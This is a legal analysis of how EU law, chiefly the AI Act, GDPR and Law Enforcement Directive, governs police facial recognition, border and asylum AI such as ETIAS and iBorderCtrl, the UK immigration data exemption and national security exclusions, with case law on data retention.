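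The police have a good case for withholding watchlists, camera positions and error rates that a criminal could exploit. Their case for hiding that a force owns a face-matching tool is much weaker. Live recognition needs a published national law anyway, and public knowledge of the technology has not made it useless. A public register entry that named the tool, its supplier and its general purpose would reveal little to a gang but a great deal to a defence lawyer. The register would not be enough to find a faulty system, however, because that requires the documentation and data, which only the regulator can access.

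### Who supervises the police

A state's data protection authority supervises high-risk police AI unless the state picks an equally independent body under Article 74(8). This makes sense because these authorities already know the police's databases. But even before they were given this task, 80% of national authorities lacked the funds for their existing duties, according to a 2021 European Data Protection Board survey cited by Statewatch.

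Providers of most police AI systems check their own compliance before release, as providers of benefits systems do. Biometric systems may need an outside assessment, particularly if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. For police systems, the authority that later supervises the system carries out this assessment. Other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation about a police system, but since July 2026 the Act has required them to request it through the supervisory authority.

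The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, exclusive power over some AI systems built on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. This power applies where the same company or group of companies develops both the model and the system. Article 75(1) makes an exception for systems "provided by" law enforcement and border authorities, which stay under national supervisors.

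The exception is badly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which covers banks and other financial institutions, but police systems fall under Article 74(8). Read literally, the condition would mean that the exception never covers police systems. A court would probably apply the condition only to financial institutions, because the introduction to the amendment says that national authorities should remain responsible in sectors with specific supervision.

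Even on that reading, the exception covers few systems, because hardly any police force develops its own general-purpose model. If a force buys a case-file analysis assistant from the company that made the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the police. The two supervisors must cooperate, and the national authority must help the AI Office when it needs access to a public authority's data or system. This division might work well, since the AI Office knows the models and the national authority knows the police. But neither supervisor alone could determine whether a fault, such as a biased summary of witness statements, came from the model, the assistant or the way officers used it.

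### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament changed three laws so that the police could act against Pride marches. The first change let the police ban assemblies that breached a 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted minors' access to depictions of homosexuality. The second made taking part in a banned assembly a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. The third let the police use facial recognition for any petty offence.

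More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite a ban, and the police later announced that they would not pursue participants. The law could still have deterred others. A year later, six organisations, including Amnesty International Hungary, said in an open appeal that the law's obvious purpose was intimidation, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

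Live recognition at such a march would be illegal if the AI Act's ban applied, because attending a banned march is not one of the 16 listed crimes. But the ban covers only "law enforcement", which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences and threats to public security. Hungary could argue that a petty offence is neither, which would absurdly give the police more freedom to pursue a trivial breach than a burglary. The argument would probably fail. As with tax surcharges, the national label does not decide whether an offence is criminal, and the Court of Justice has already treated traffic offences that carry penalty points as criminal.

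Hungary could more plausibly have said that its police compare still images afterwards, while rights groups argued that the system could work fast enough to count as live. Even once Article 26(10) applies, it might not prevent a later search. A picture of someone at a banned march is an objective fact directly linked to the offence, so the police might not need approval to identify that person.

Older law creates stronger obstacles. Under Article 10 of the LED, the police would have to show that identifying thousands of marchers was strictly necessary to collect fines of this size. Images of people at a Pride march may also reveal their political opinions or sexual orientation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar case in 2023. Russian police had used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist,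 and a court fined him for not giving notice of his protest. The Court found that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester breached his rights to private life and free expression.

Politics and a different part of EU law eventually changed the situation. In April 2026, the Court of Justice held that the rule in the child protection law on which the assembly ban relied was contrary to EU law. Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May, and the police let Pride go ahead in June. But as HVG reported, the 2025 rules were still in force at the time, and the organisations asked parliament to restore the old limits on facial recognition and consult the public on which offences should justify its use. In October, parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the child protection law (Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era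 law* (2026)). It is unclear whether it has also narrowed the separate facial recognition law. If it has not, the police still have the wider power for every other petty offence.

### Germany's plans to search the internet for faces

Daniela Klette, an alleged member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for decades when journalists uploaded her wanted photograph to PimEyes, a public search engine for faces, in late 2023. They found her in pictures of a dance group in Berlin, and the police arrested her a few weeks later. Kolain (2025) recounts in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement* that people asked why the police could not do what a few journalists had done.

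After a deadly knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the German government proposed letting the federal police forces search the internet for faces and voices. The Federal Data Protection Commissioner objected that the bill did not outline how the technology would work, and so could not contain suitable safeguards. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill with changes, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, rejected the police powers because the conservative opposition thought the changes had weakened them. According to Statewatch, the European Commission had reportedly also warned the government that such searches would be illegal.

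Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. This is the legal difficulty with police use of face search engines, which convert each face into a series of numbers and look for similar series. Before the police can find one suspect among billions of pictures, someone must have collected and converted the faces of everyone else, so even a targeted search relies on untargeted collection.

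Deleting all the images after each search would not avoid the ban, because the Act makes no exception for temporary databases. The government would also have to collect the images again for every search, which hardly seems practical for the whole internet. Buying access to a commercial service would not help either, because the ban also covers using such a system. A narrower search might be lawful. The Commission's guidelines treat collecting pictures of a specific person as targeted, so the police could probably check the public accounts of a suspect's known contacts if a precise national law allowed it. Such a search might have been enough to find Klette if the police had known whom she danced with, but they did not.

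On 10 July 2026, Germany's Bundestag voted on a new Federal Police Act (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über erweiterte Befugnisse für die Bundespolizei*). It approved live facial recognition for the force, which guards railways, airports and borders (taz (2026), in *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). In the same week, campaigners presented more than 167,000 signatures against separate bills on digital police powers (Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). These bills would let police search for faces on the internet and use software that links and analyses large amounts of data.

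At an interior committee hearing on 21 September, expert opinions on the bills ranged from approval, sometimes with requests for changes, to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) reports that experts told the committee the bills went much too far and might not survive in court.

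The German constitution may be as much of an obstacle as EU law. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg on automated police data analysis because they let the police search many people's data without a sufficiently specific threat. Kolain therefore suggests that police, developers and regulators first use a sandbox to work out what a lawful tool would look like, and that parliament then base the law on their findings. This would address the Commissioner's complaint about vague powers, but it would not help with internet-wide searches, because the bans in Article 5 also apply to sandboxes.

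## Which safeguards apply in migration, asylum and border control?

Border officials do both administrative and police work. An officer who examines a passport is carrying out an immigration check, but she may open a criminal investigation if the passport is forged. Separate EU data protection laws cover these two tasks, and a third covers EU agencies such as Frontex. The AI Act classes many border systems as high-risk, but it leaves some out and lets lawmakers drop one of its main protections against false face matches.

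### Which data protection law applies

The GDPR covers immigration administration, such as visas, residence permits, asylum claims and routine border checks. The LED applies when an authority investigates crime. The boundary between them depends partly on national law. Germany punishes unauthorised entry as a crime, while Spain treats it as an administrative offence. The same database search, made for the same reason, could therefore fall under the LED in Germany and the GDPR in Spain.

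Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 applies to the EU's own bodies, including Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police and migration databases. It follows the GDPR closely, and its Article 24 gives the same protection against solely automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate chapter, modelled on the LED, covers agencies that do police work. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the regulation but can fine an agency no more than 50,000 euros per breach and 500,000 euros a year. Agencies can restrict people's rights through internal rules on matters concerning their own operation, as long as they publish those rules. A national authority cannot exempt itself in this way, as a case involving the Latvian tax office established.

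These laws can all apply to one traveller. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned travel permit for visitors who do not need a visa. Under the regulation that created it (European Union, 2018), Frontex and eu-LISA follow the data protection law for EU bodies. The national offices that assess applications follow the GDPR, including when they decide whether to refuse a permit, but the LED applies while they look for signs of terrorism or other serious crime. Europol, the EU's police agency, has its own rules. An applicant who suspects that an old police record led to her refusal may have to write to several authorities to find out who holds the record.

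Information also moves between regimes. Frontex officers interview newly arrived migrants, partly to learn about smuggling routes. In a reprimand made public in 2025, the Supervisor found that Frontex had routinely passed data about suspected smugglers from these interviews to Europol without checking whether each transfer was strictly necessary.

### What the AI Act covers at the border

Point 7 of Annex III lists four kinds of high-risk system that public authorities or EU agencies may use in migration, asylum and border control:

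- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the risk a person poses when entering or after entering a member state, such as a security, health or irregular migration risk;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of the evidence;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except by verifying travel documents.

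The EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from their speech, according to Statewatch. Officials would use the result to judge whether an applicant comes from the country she names, so the tool would probably fall under the third entry. Its developer would then have to test it on enough speakers of each dialect. Once the high-risk rules apply, an applicant whom officials rejected partly because of the tool could ask for an explanation under Article 86.

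Forecasting tools are the most important omission from point 7. A system that predicts how many people will try to cross a stretch of sea next week is not covered because it does not assess any individual. A government could use the forecast to prepare shelters and rescue boats, or to send patrols to turn people back. During the negotiations, migrants' rights groups asked for a ban on using forecasts to turn people back. Recital 60 only warns authorities not to use AI to get around their duties under the Refugee Convention.

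Other uses are hard to classify. Statewatch found studies for the EU institutions that suggested using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres and to monitor how well individual migrants integrate, though it knew of no authority doing either. Detention software would be high-risk if it rated how likely someone was to abscond, but perhaps not if it only assigned people to empty beds. Integration scores might fall outside point 7 unless officials used them to decide on residence permits.

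A developer can also use the exception in Article 6(3) for tools that only prepare a decision, such as those that translate initial documents (Recital 53). Exempting translation tools is sensible for most offices, but asylum claims often depend on whether a person's story is consistent. If the software mistranslates a date, an honest applicant may seem to contradict herself, and nobody will have tested the software as a high-risk system.

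Statewatch also criticises the Act for excluding people outside the EU, although several EU systems are aimed at them. The Act's scope, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers affected people only if they are "located in the Union". A visa applicant in Nairobi may therefore be unable to claim an explanation under Article 86. The developer and the authority must still meet their own duties, wherever the applicant lives. The GDPR, by contrast, protects anyone whose data an authority in the EU handles.

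### Emotion recognition and the iBorderCtrl project

Border agencies, like the police, may use emotion recognition on the public, because the AI Act bans it only in workplaces and schools. They may not use it to monitor their own guards, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice. The definition covers inferring from someone's face that they intend to overstay, but not analysing the written transcript of an interview.

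Recital 44 justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education by the imbalance of power and the weakness of the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so inconsistently. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker facing a foreign official, but the Act treats emotion recognition in migration as high-risk instead of banning it. In principle, that should keep out tools that do not work, since the developer must test their accuracy and declare it. The Charter also helps, because it requires limits on rights to be suited to their aim, and a lie detector that does not work fails that requirement.

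Between 2016 and 2019 the EU gave about 4.5 million euros to iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested automated lie detection on volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before travelling, a volunteer sat in front of a webcam while an animated border guard asked questions, for example about the contents of a suitcase. Software analysed tiny facial movements for signs of deceit and produced a risk score, which a human guard could use at the border to decide how closely to check the person.

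In an early test with 32 people, the software was right about three times in four. At that rate, if 10 of every 1,000 travellers lied, it would flag seven or eight of the liars and about 248 honest people. A journalist who tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 said she answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as false.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted to see the project's assessments of its ethics and legality. In 2018 he asked the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for the documents. The agency refused most of the request to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to consider releasing passages that did not concern the project's own technology, such as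 general discussion of the law and ethics of automated lie detection. It let the agency withhold the rest, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. The courts found that the results the project had to publish would inform the public well enough.

The obstacle in this case was ordinary commercial confidentiality, which would have applied to research on any subject. But a debate about whether to build a lie detector for borders is most useful before the results come out. The AI Act would help somewhat if the EU funded a similar project now. It exempts research and development but not testing in real-world conditions, so a supervisory authority would have to approve a trial with travellers at a real border. Outside law enforcement, the trial would also need the participants' informed consent.

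### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares the faces in a passport queue with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to Recital 73, these checks should not cause needless delay, and it can be enough for the system to log each person's check.

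The rule requiring a second check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers" it disproportionate. A border force cannot decide this for itself, but the article does not specify what would make a second check disproportionate or what should replace it. The ordinary duty of human oversight still applies. The rule also does not cover fingerprint scanners on which travellers place their own fingers, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement.

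Suppose cameras at an airport scan 100,000 travellers a day, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The system flags nine of those 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. An officer who compares the photographs accepts 10% of the false matches and 95% of the true ones. A second officer, who does not know what the first one decided, has the same error rates.

| Check | False matches left | True matches left | Share of matches that are correct |
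|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| One officer | 10 | 8.6 | 46% |
| Two officers | 1 | 8.1 | 89% |

Adding a second officer to check matches reduces the share of innocent people among those the border force stops from more than half to about one in nine. This adds little work because the second officer only looks at the 19 or so matches that the first accepted. However, the force also misses one more wanted person about every two days.

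An error rate of 10% is not pessimistic. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs of someone other than the person in front of them. Lookalikes chosen by software may be even harder to tell apart. The second check also helps much less if it is not independent. If the second officer knows that a colleague has accepted the match and therefore rejects only half of the remaining false matches, five innocent people are left instead of one.

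A law that dropped the second check before an arrest or a refusal of entry would be hard to defend as proportionate. Governments could argue that a remote border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but a colleague elsewhere could check the photographs on a screen. Their better argument is that a match may lead to nothing more than a second look at a passport, but that only justifies an exception for minor measures.

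### How ETIAS will profile travellers

Travellers from almost 60 visa-exempt countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, will need an ETIAS permit to visit 30 European countries, according to eu-LISA's *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*. They will pay 20 euros and fill in an online form, where they must give details such as their address, level of education and type of job, and report any serious convictions, stays in war zones and orders to leave a country.

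Software will compare each application with police and migration databases and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime. It will also apply "screening rules", which Article 33 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) openly calls an algorithm that enables profiling. Officials build them in stages:

1. The Commission defines the general risks. It uses statistics on groups of travellers who unusually often overstay or whom officials unusually often refuse, correlations between answers on the form and overstaying, and evidence from member states and health bodies.
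2. The Commission then specifies particular risks, which it must review at least every six months.
3. The ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, turns these into risk indicators. An indicator combines one or more of age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and job group.
4. The Central Unit must assess the indicators before and after using them, and consult a screening board.

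An indicator might flag men in their twenties from a certain city who have no secondary education. Like a tax risk score, it would show only that someone resembles people who caused problems. The statistics may also reinforce themselves, as in crime prediction. Closer checks on a group will probably lead to more refusals, which then count as evidence that the group is risky. Overstaying figures are less vulnerable to this because they record what travellers did.

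Under the ETIAS regulation, indicators may not be based solely on sex or age, and may never be based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion or certain other traits. The regulation does not expressly prohibit using nationality alone. But according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, a group of experts, gave nationality and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. It cited a resident of Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American.

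This is hard to reconcile with a regulation that lists both features as permitted. The likely compromise is that Frontex may combine them with other features if the result does not single out an ethnic group, but Frontex would have to test for that without collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) describes the board's function as advisory, so the board can recommend changes but not impose them.

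### What human review and appeal will offer

If the software finds nothing, it issues the permit without any official seeing the application. If there is a hit, staff of the Central Unit have 12 hours to check whether it is genuine. This check helps catch false hits in the databases, where two people may share a name and date of birth. It does little for risk indicators, because it can only confirm that the applicant belongs to the group the indicator describes.

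The case then goes to the national unit of one member state. If only a risk indicator caused the hit, this is usually the country the applicant intends to visit first. The unit may never refuse a permit automatically because of an indicator. An official must assess the applicant individually, record the reasons and sign off under her own name. She may ask the applicant for documents or, exceptionally, for an interview. Without such a request, the unit must decide within 96 hours of the application. These guarantees are stronger than those in most national laws, but how well they protect applicants will depend on the workload. An official with a hundred flagged applications and four days to decide them may come to refuse people just because they were flagged, and *SCHUFA* suggests that such a refusal would count as solely automated.

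The official must refuse if the passport is on record as stolen, if a member state has entered an alert to keep the person out, or if another state that supplied the data gives a negative opinion.

The refusal email gives the name of the national unit, the ground for refusal, such as "illegal immigration risk", and instructions for appealing. It need not identify the indicator the applicant matched. The official's reasons stay in the file, and the official need not add any where the refusal rests on another state's objection. Applicants can appeal only in the country that refused them, under its law and probably from abroad. They may also apply again, since one refusal does not automatically lead to another.

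The Court of Justice has already ruled on a similar veto in visa law. In 2020 it considered the cases of an Egyptian and a Syrian whom the Netherlands had refused visas because Hungary and Germany, respectively, had objected. It held that a refusal must identify the objecting state and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate, so that the applicant can seek a remedy in that state. The same principle should apply to ETIAS. Riehle's *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* reports that in late 2025 the guidance board issued a note on applicants' right to a judicial remedy.

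If an official has doubts about an application but not enough grounds to refuse it, she can issue the permit with a flag that recommends a closer check on arrival. Only border authorities can see the flag, so the applicant may not know about it.

### Whether ETIAS is ready

ETIAS is still not in operation in late 2026. The Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of the year, but in July it told the consumer organisation Which? only that it would set a date once all conditions were in place (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). ETIAS depends on the Entry/Exit System, which records the fingerprints and faces of non-EU travellers and has caused long queues at some airports. In October, Corry (2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*) linked the latest delay to that system, and Rowland (2026, *ETIAS*) considered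 a launch in 2026 unlikely.

The legal preparations are also behind schedule. According to Statewatch, Frontex warned in a March 2026 report of a growing risk because the data protection impact assessment for ETIAS was not ready, and blamed legal uncertainty on guidance that the Commission should have issued in 2024. eu-LISA's *EES-ETIAS Advisory Group reviews progress*, which may be earlier or later than the Frontex report, described the assessment as undergoing its final update. The GDPR's counterpart for EU bodies requires such an assessment before processing starts, so the delay to ETIAS has left time to finish it.

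Whether ETIAS will use AI is also unclear. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA has announced that AI would be permitted, and that the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula warns that all options remain open. ETIAS would be an AI system if a model learned its own indicators, but not if officials wrote fixed ones. An ETIAS that used such a model would be high-risk under point 7, although the legacy clause for large EU databases could delay most duties until the end of 2030. The model would also be hard to reconcile with Article 33, which leaves the indicators to the Central Unit, and with the Court's ruling against self-learning criteria for passenger data. AI that only suggested indicators to staff would be easier to defend.

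The Court may soon have to rule on ETIAS itself. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the law that set up the country's ETIAS national unit, and in December 2025 the Belgian Constitutional Court referred a question to the EU Court of Justice. The question, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026), concerns the EU regulation and not only the Belgian law. The regulation defines a security risk as a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations" of any member state. The Belgian court asks whether that definition is too vague for a law that must specify why authorities process personal data. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* also lists AI screening among the subjects of the case, but the published question does not mention it, so the Court may leave that issue open.

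### The British immigration exemption

An authority can also use a restriction under Article 23 of the GDPR to limit what migrants learn about their files. The British immigration exemption is the most fully litigated example. The courts twice reviewed it against the requirements in Article 23(2), and the government had to rewrite it both times.

The Data Protection Act 2018 let any organisation, not only the Home Office, set aside several GDPR rights to the extent that respecting them would be likely to prejudice "the maintenance of effective immigration control". These included the rights to information, access, erasure and objection. The Act did not define effective immigration control or add any safeguards specific to the exemption. The government argued that a person it planned to detain or remove could disappear if he asked for his file and learned of the plan.

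For many migrants, their Home Office file is the only record of what the department believes about them, and their lawyers need it to correct mistakes and prepare appeals. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, challenged the exemption in court. The case revealed that the Home Office had relied on it in about 60% of immigration-related access requests, though that figure does not show how much it withheld each time.

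The High Court rejected the claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2021. It held that Article 23(2) requires the legislation itself to contain specific provisions on matters such as safeguards against abuse, and that the Act had none. It did not rule that immigration control could never justify a restriction. The court gave the government until the end of January 2022 to change the law.

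Ministers then drafted regulations, which Parliament approved. From January 2022 only the Home Secretary could use the exemption. The Home Office had to write a policy on using it, take that policy into account, record each use, and normally tell the person concerned.

The two groups sued again because the most important safeguards were now in a policy document, which ministers could rewrite without asking Parliament and officials only had to take into account. The High Court agreed with them in March 2023, holding that the safeguards had to be in the legislation, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling that December.

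The UK Parliament approved a second set of regulations, in force since March 2024, that wrote the safeguards into the Data Protection Act 2018. The Home Office must now decide whether to use the immigration exemption separately for each request and each right. It must consider the person's vulnerability and the UK's obligations under refugee and human rights law. It may use the exemption only if there is a substantial risk of prejudice to immigration control that outweighs the harm to the person, and if using it is necessary and proportionate. It must also tell the person that it has used the exemption and how to complain, unless telling them would prejudice immigration control.

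These judgments do not bind courts in the EU, but Article 23(2) has the same wording there. They suggest that a migration authority cannot meet the article's requirements with internal guidance, however careful. They also show how slow it can be to enforce those requirements through litigation. Both times, the courts left the exemption in force while ministers redrafted it, so the Home Office could refuse requests under an inadequate law for almost six years.

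## How far can national security displace the general rules?

The British government had to rewrite its immigration exemption twice because the GDPR still applied to the Home Office, so judges could test the exemption against it. Courts can lose that standard when national security is involved. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes national security from the Act's scope. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) do not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, which, according to the Court of Justice, include activities meant to safeguard national security. How far these exclusions reach depends on whether an activity falls outside EU law because of its purpose or because of who carries it out.

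### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes, such as an AI-generated threat assessment from a foreign partner intelligence service. Both exclusions cover private contractors as well as the services they work for.

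artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* contains the official reasons. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. Intelligence work also has its own operational needs and national rules. For armed forces, the lawmakers considered public international law the better framework, particularly where AI helps to use lethal force.

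The treaty did not oblige the EU to write this exclusion, as Constantino and van der Linden (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*. The Court of Justice had already held in 2020 that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The paper also gives a good example in support of the governments' side. The Dutch intelligence services work under a 2017 statute that requires accurate, complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, much as the AI Act would, so a second set of rules might add little there. But a country with a much weaker statute gets the same exemption, because Article 2(3) does not require national law to protect people equally well.

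Governments have a practical reason for exempting suppliers too. A company that had to document its system and open it to inspectors would reveal what an intelligence service can do. For police technology, the AI Act addresses the same concern with a non-public register and security clearance for inspectors, so lawmakers had a milder option than an exemption.

The word "exclusively" matters when purposes mix. Recital 24 deals with three situations:

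- **An intelligence service lends its tool to the police.** The Act applies to the police's use of it.
- **A company sells one tool for both intelligence and police work.** The company must comply, but the intelligence service may still use the tool outside the Act.
- **An intelligence service adopts a tool that a company sold for police work.** The service's use falls outside the Act, even if it modifies the tool.

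Lending is the hardest of these to supervise, partly because a regulator can only inspect a tool it knows about. The developer never had to examine the training data or keep technical documentation, and the police can hardly make up for that without the service's help. Because the police are using the tool for a new, high-risk purpose, they may count as its provider and take on the provider's duties. Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that anyone will fulfil these duties.

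In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exclusion. Intelligence agencies often depend on industry for their technology, and a supplier that also serves the police would need either two versions of its product or one that complies with the Act. That seems plausible for standard products such as translation or face-matching software, but less so for a tool that an agency commissions for itself.

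Recital 24 also leaves a gap where an intelligence service runs the tool itself and gives the police only the result. If the service tells the police whose face is in a photograph, they have not obviously used an AI system. National law may limit such transfers. In 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Bavaria's domestic intelligence service could pass on what it learned through covert methods only to protect particularly important interests or prosecute particularly serious crimes. But even under such a limit, the police could receive a name without knowing how often the tool identifies the wrong person.

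### The Council of Europe's version

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed it on the day it opened for signature, according to the European Commission (2025), which has proposed that the EU become a full party.

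The convention's exemption is optional, so a state may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, whereas the AI Act does not apply to them. States that use the exemption must still respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions. The convention's exemption is broader in another respect, because an activity only has to be "related to" national security, while the AI Act requires an exclusive purpose. National defence falls outside the convention entirely. A December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" national security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the final text omits that word.

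Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that the treaty's explanatory report extends it to every type of entity. The term "blanket" is largely fair, because the human rights condition only repeats duties states already have.

Those existing duties do limit what states can do. The European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life on that ground only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to Britain's bulk interception of communications. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but required independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. The British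 system failed the test, partly because a minister approved the warrants.

### Purpose or actor?

The Court of Justice addressed this question directly in *Privacy International* (C-623/17). From 2001, British ministers secretly ordered telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies their customers' traffic and location data in bulk. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The government admitted this only in November 2015, after the campaign group Privacy International had gone to court.

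The United Kingdom and several other governments argued that the EU directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications did not apply to data used for national security, because national security is the states' sole responsibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law that makes companies store data or forward them to intelligence agencies falls within the directive, whatever its purpose (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). It also held that the directive forbids bulk transmission of data to those agencies.

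The result would have been different if the agencies had tapped the cables themselves. The directive regulates how companies treat their customers' communications, so it does not apply when a state intercepts communications without imposing duties on companies. People then have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the agency ends up with the same records.

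Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act contradicts this case law. The Court accepted an exclusion only for purely governmental activity, but the AI Act extends the exclusion to private entities. Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to 2021, when the member states responded to the Court's rulings by trying to put a similar clause into a planned regulation on electronic communications. Since the Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above a regulation, a future judgment could bring the Act into line with the case law.

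The history is convincing, but the legal conclusion is doubtful. In *Privacy International* the Court explained a 2006 judgment that had placed the transfer of airline passengers' data to the United States outside EU data protection law. It considered it important that the 1995 data protection directive excluded operations concerning state security no matter who carried them out, while the GDPR excludes police work only when the competent authorities do it. The AI Act returns to the older kind of wording, and lawmakers are generally free to decide how far a regulation extends. A court could read "exclusively" strictly, but it would have trouble ignoring the words "regardless of the type of entity".

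Vogiatzoglou argues more convincingly that an activity outside the AI Act can still be subject to other EU law. If a government orders a phone company to run an AI tool on its customers' records, the tool's national security purpose exempts it from the AI Act. The order must still comply with the Charter and with the communications directive, which applies because a phone company does the processing. Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that EU data protection law also applies whenever a private company originally collected the data. The 2020 judgments do not settle that, because they concern companies' obligations, not what an agency does with the data once it has them.

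The exclusion also depends on what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same terms, but governs much of it. The Court distinguishes the two by the seriousness of the threat, and a threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can apply such a test when an AI system goes on sale, because the threat may change later.

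A loose connection with the intelligence services is not enough to displace the general rules. An Austrian parliamentary committee investigated suspected political influence over the country's domestic intelligence agency, and published a witness's full name against his wishes. In January 2024 the Court held that the GDPR applied because the committee's inquiry was not itself an activity that safeguarded national security.

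### Ten years of rulings on data retention

Governments have repeatedly asked the Court whether they may require telecoms companies to store everyone's data. Its answers show whether a limit on security powers holds when governments keep challenging it.

| Judgment | What states may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Require storage to fight serious crime, but not of everyone's data under the 2006 directive | Clear limits on whose data companies store, for how long and who may see them |
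| *Tele2* (2016) | Require targeted storage to fight serious crime | An objective link to crime, and normally prior review of access by a court or independent body |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Require storage of everyone's data during a serious threat to national security, and of all IP addresses to fight serious crime | A genuine threat, a time limit and binding review by a court or independent body for the security order; a strictly necessary storage period for IP addresses |
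| *Hadopi* (2024) | Require storage of all IP addresses to fight any crime | Strict separation from other data, and prior review where access could reveal details of private life |

In *Tele2*, the Court of Justice held that national laws were open to the same objection that had led it to strike down the EU's own directive. States could still require targeted storage of data on people connected with a serious crime, or from areas with a high risk of one. Several governments found this impractical, because the police rarely know in advance whose records they will need.

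In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court gave governments part of what they wanted. It reasoned that protecting the state from collapse or terrorism is more important than fighting even serious crime, and can therefore justify a deeper intrusion into privacy. A government facing a serious and genuine threat may order companies to store all traffic and location data for a limited period, and may extend the order if the threat persists.

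During such a threat, a government may also have software analyse the traffic and location data of all users. In a case about French algorithms that search network data for signs of terrorism, the Court required the criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine every positive result before the authorities act against anyone. An intelligence service that replaced such an algorithm with a machine learning model would not need to follow the AI Act, but it would still have to apply these safeguards if it made companies run the model.

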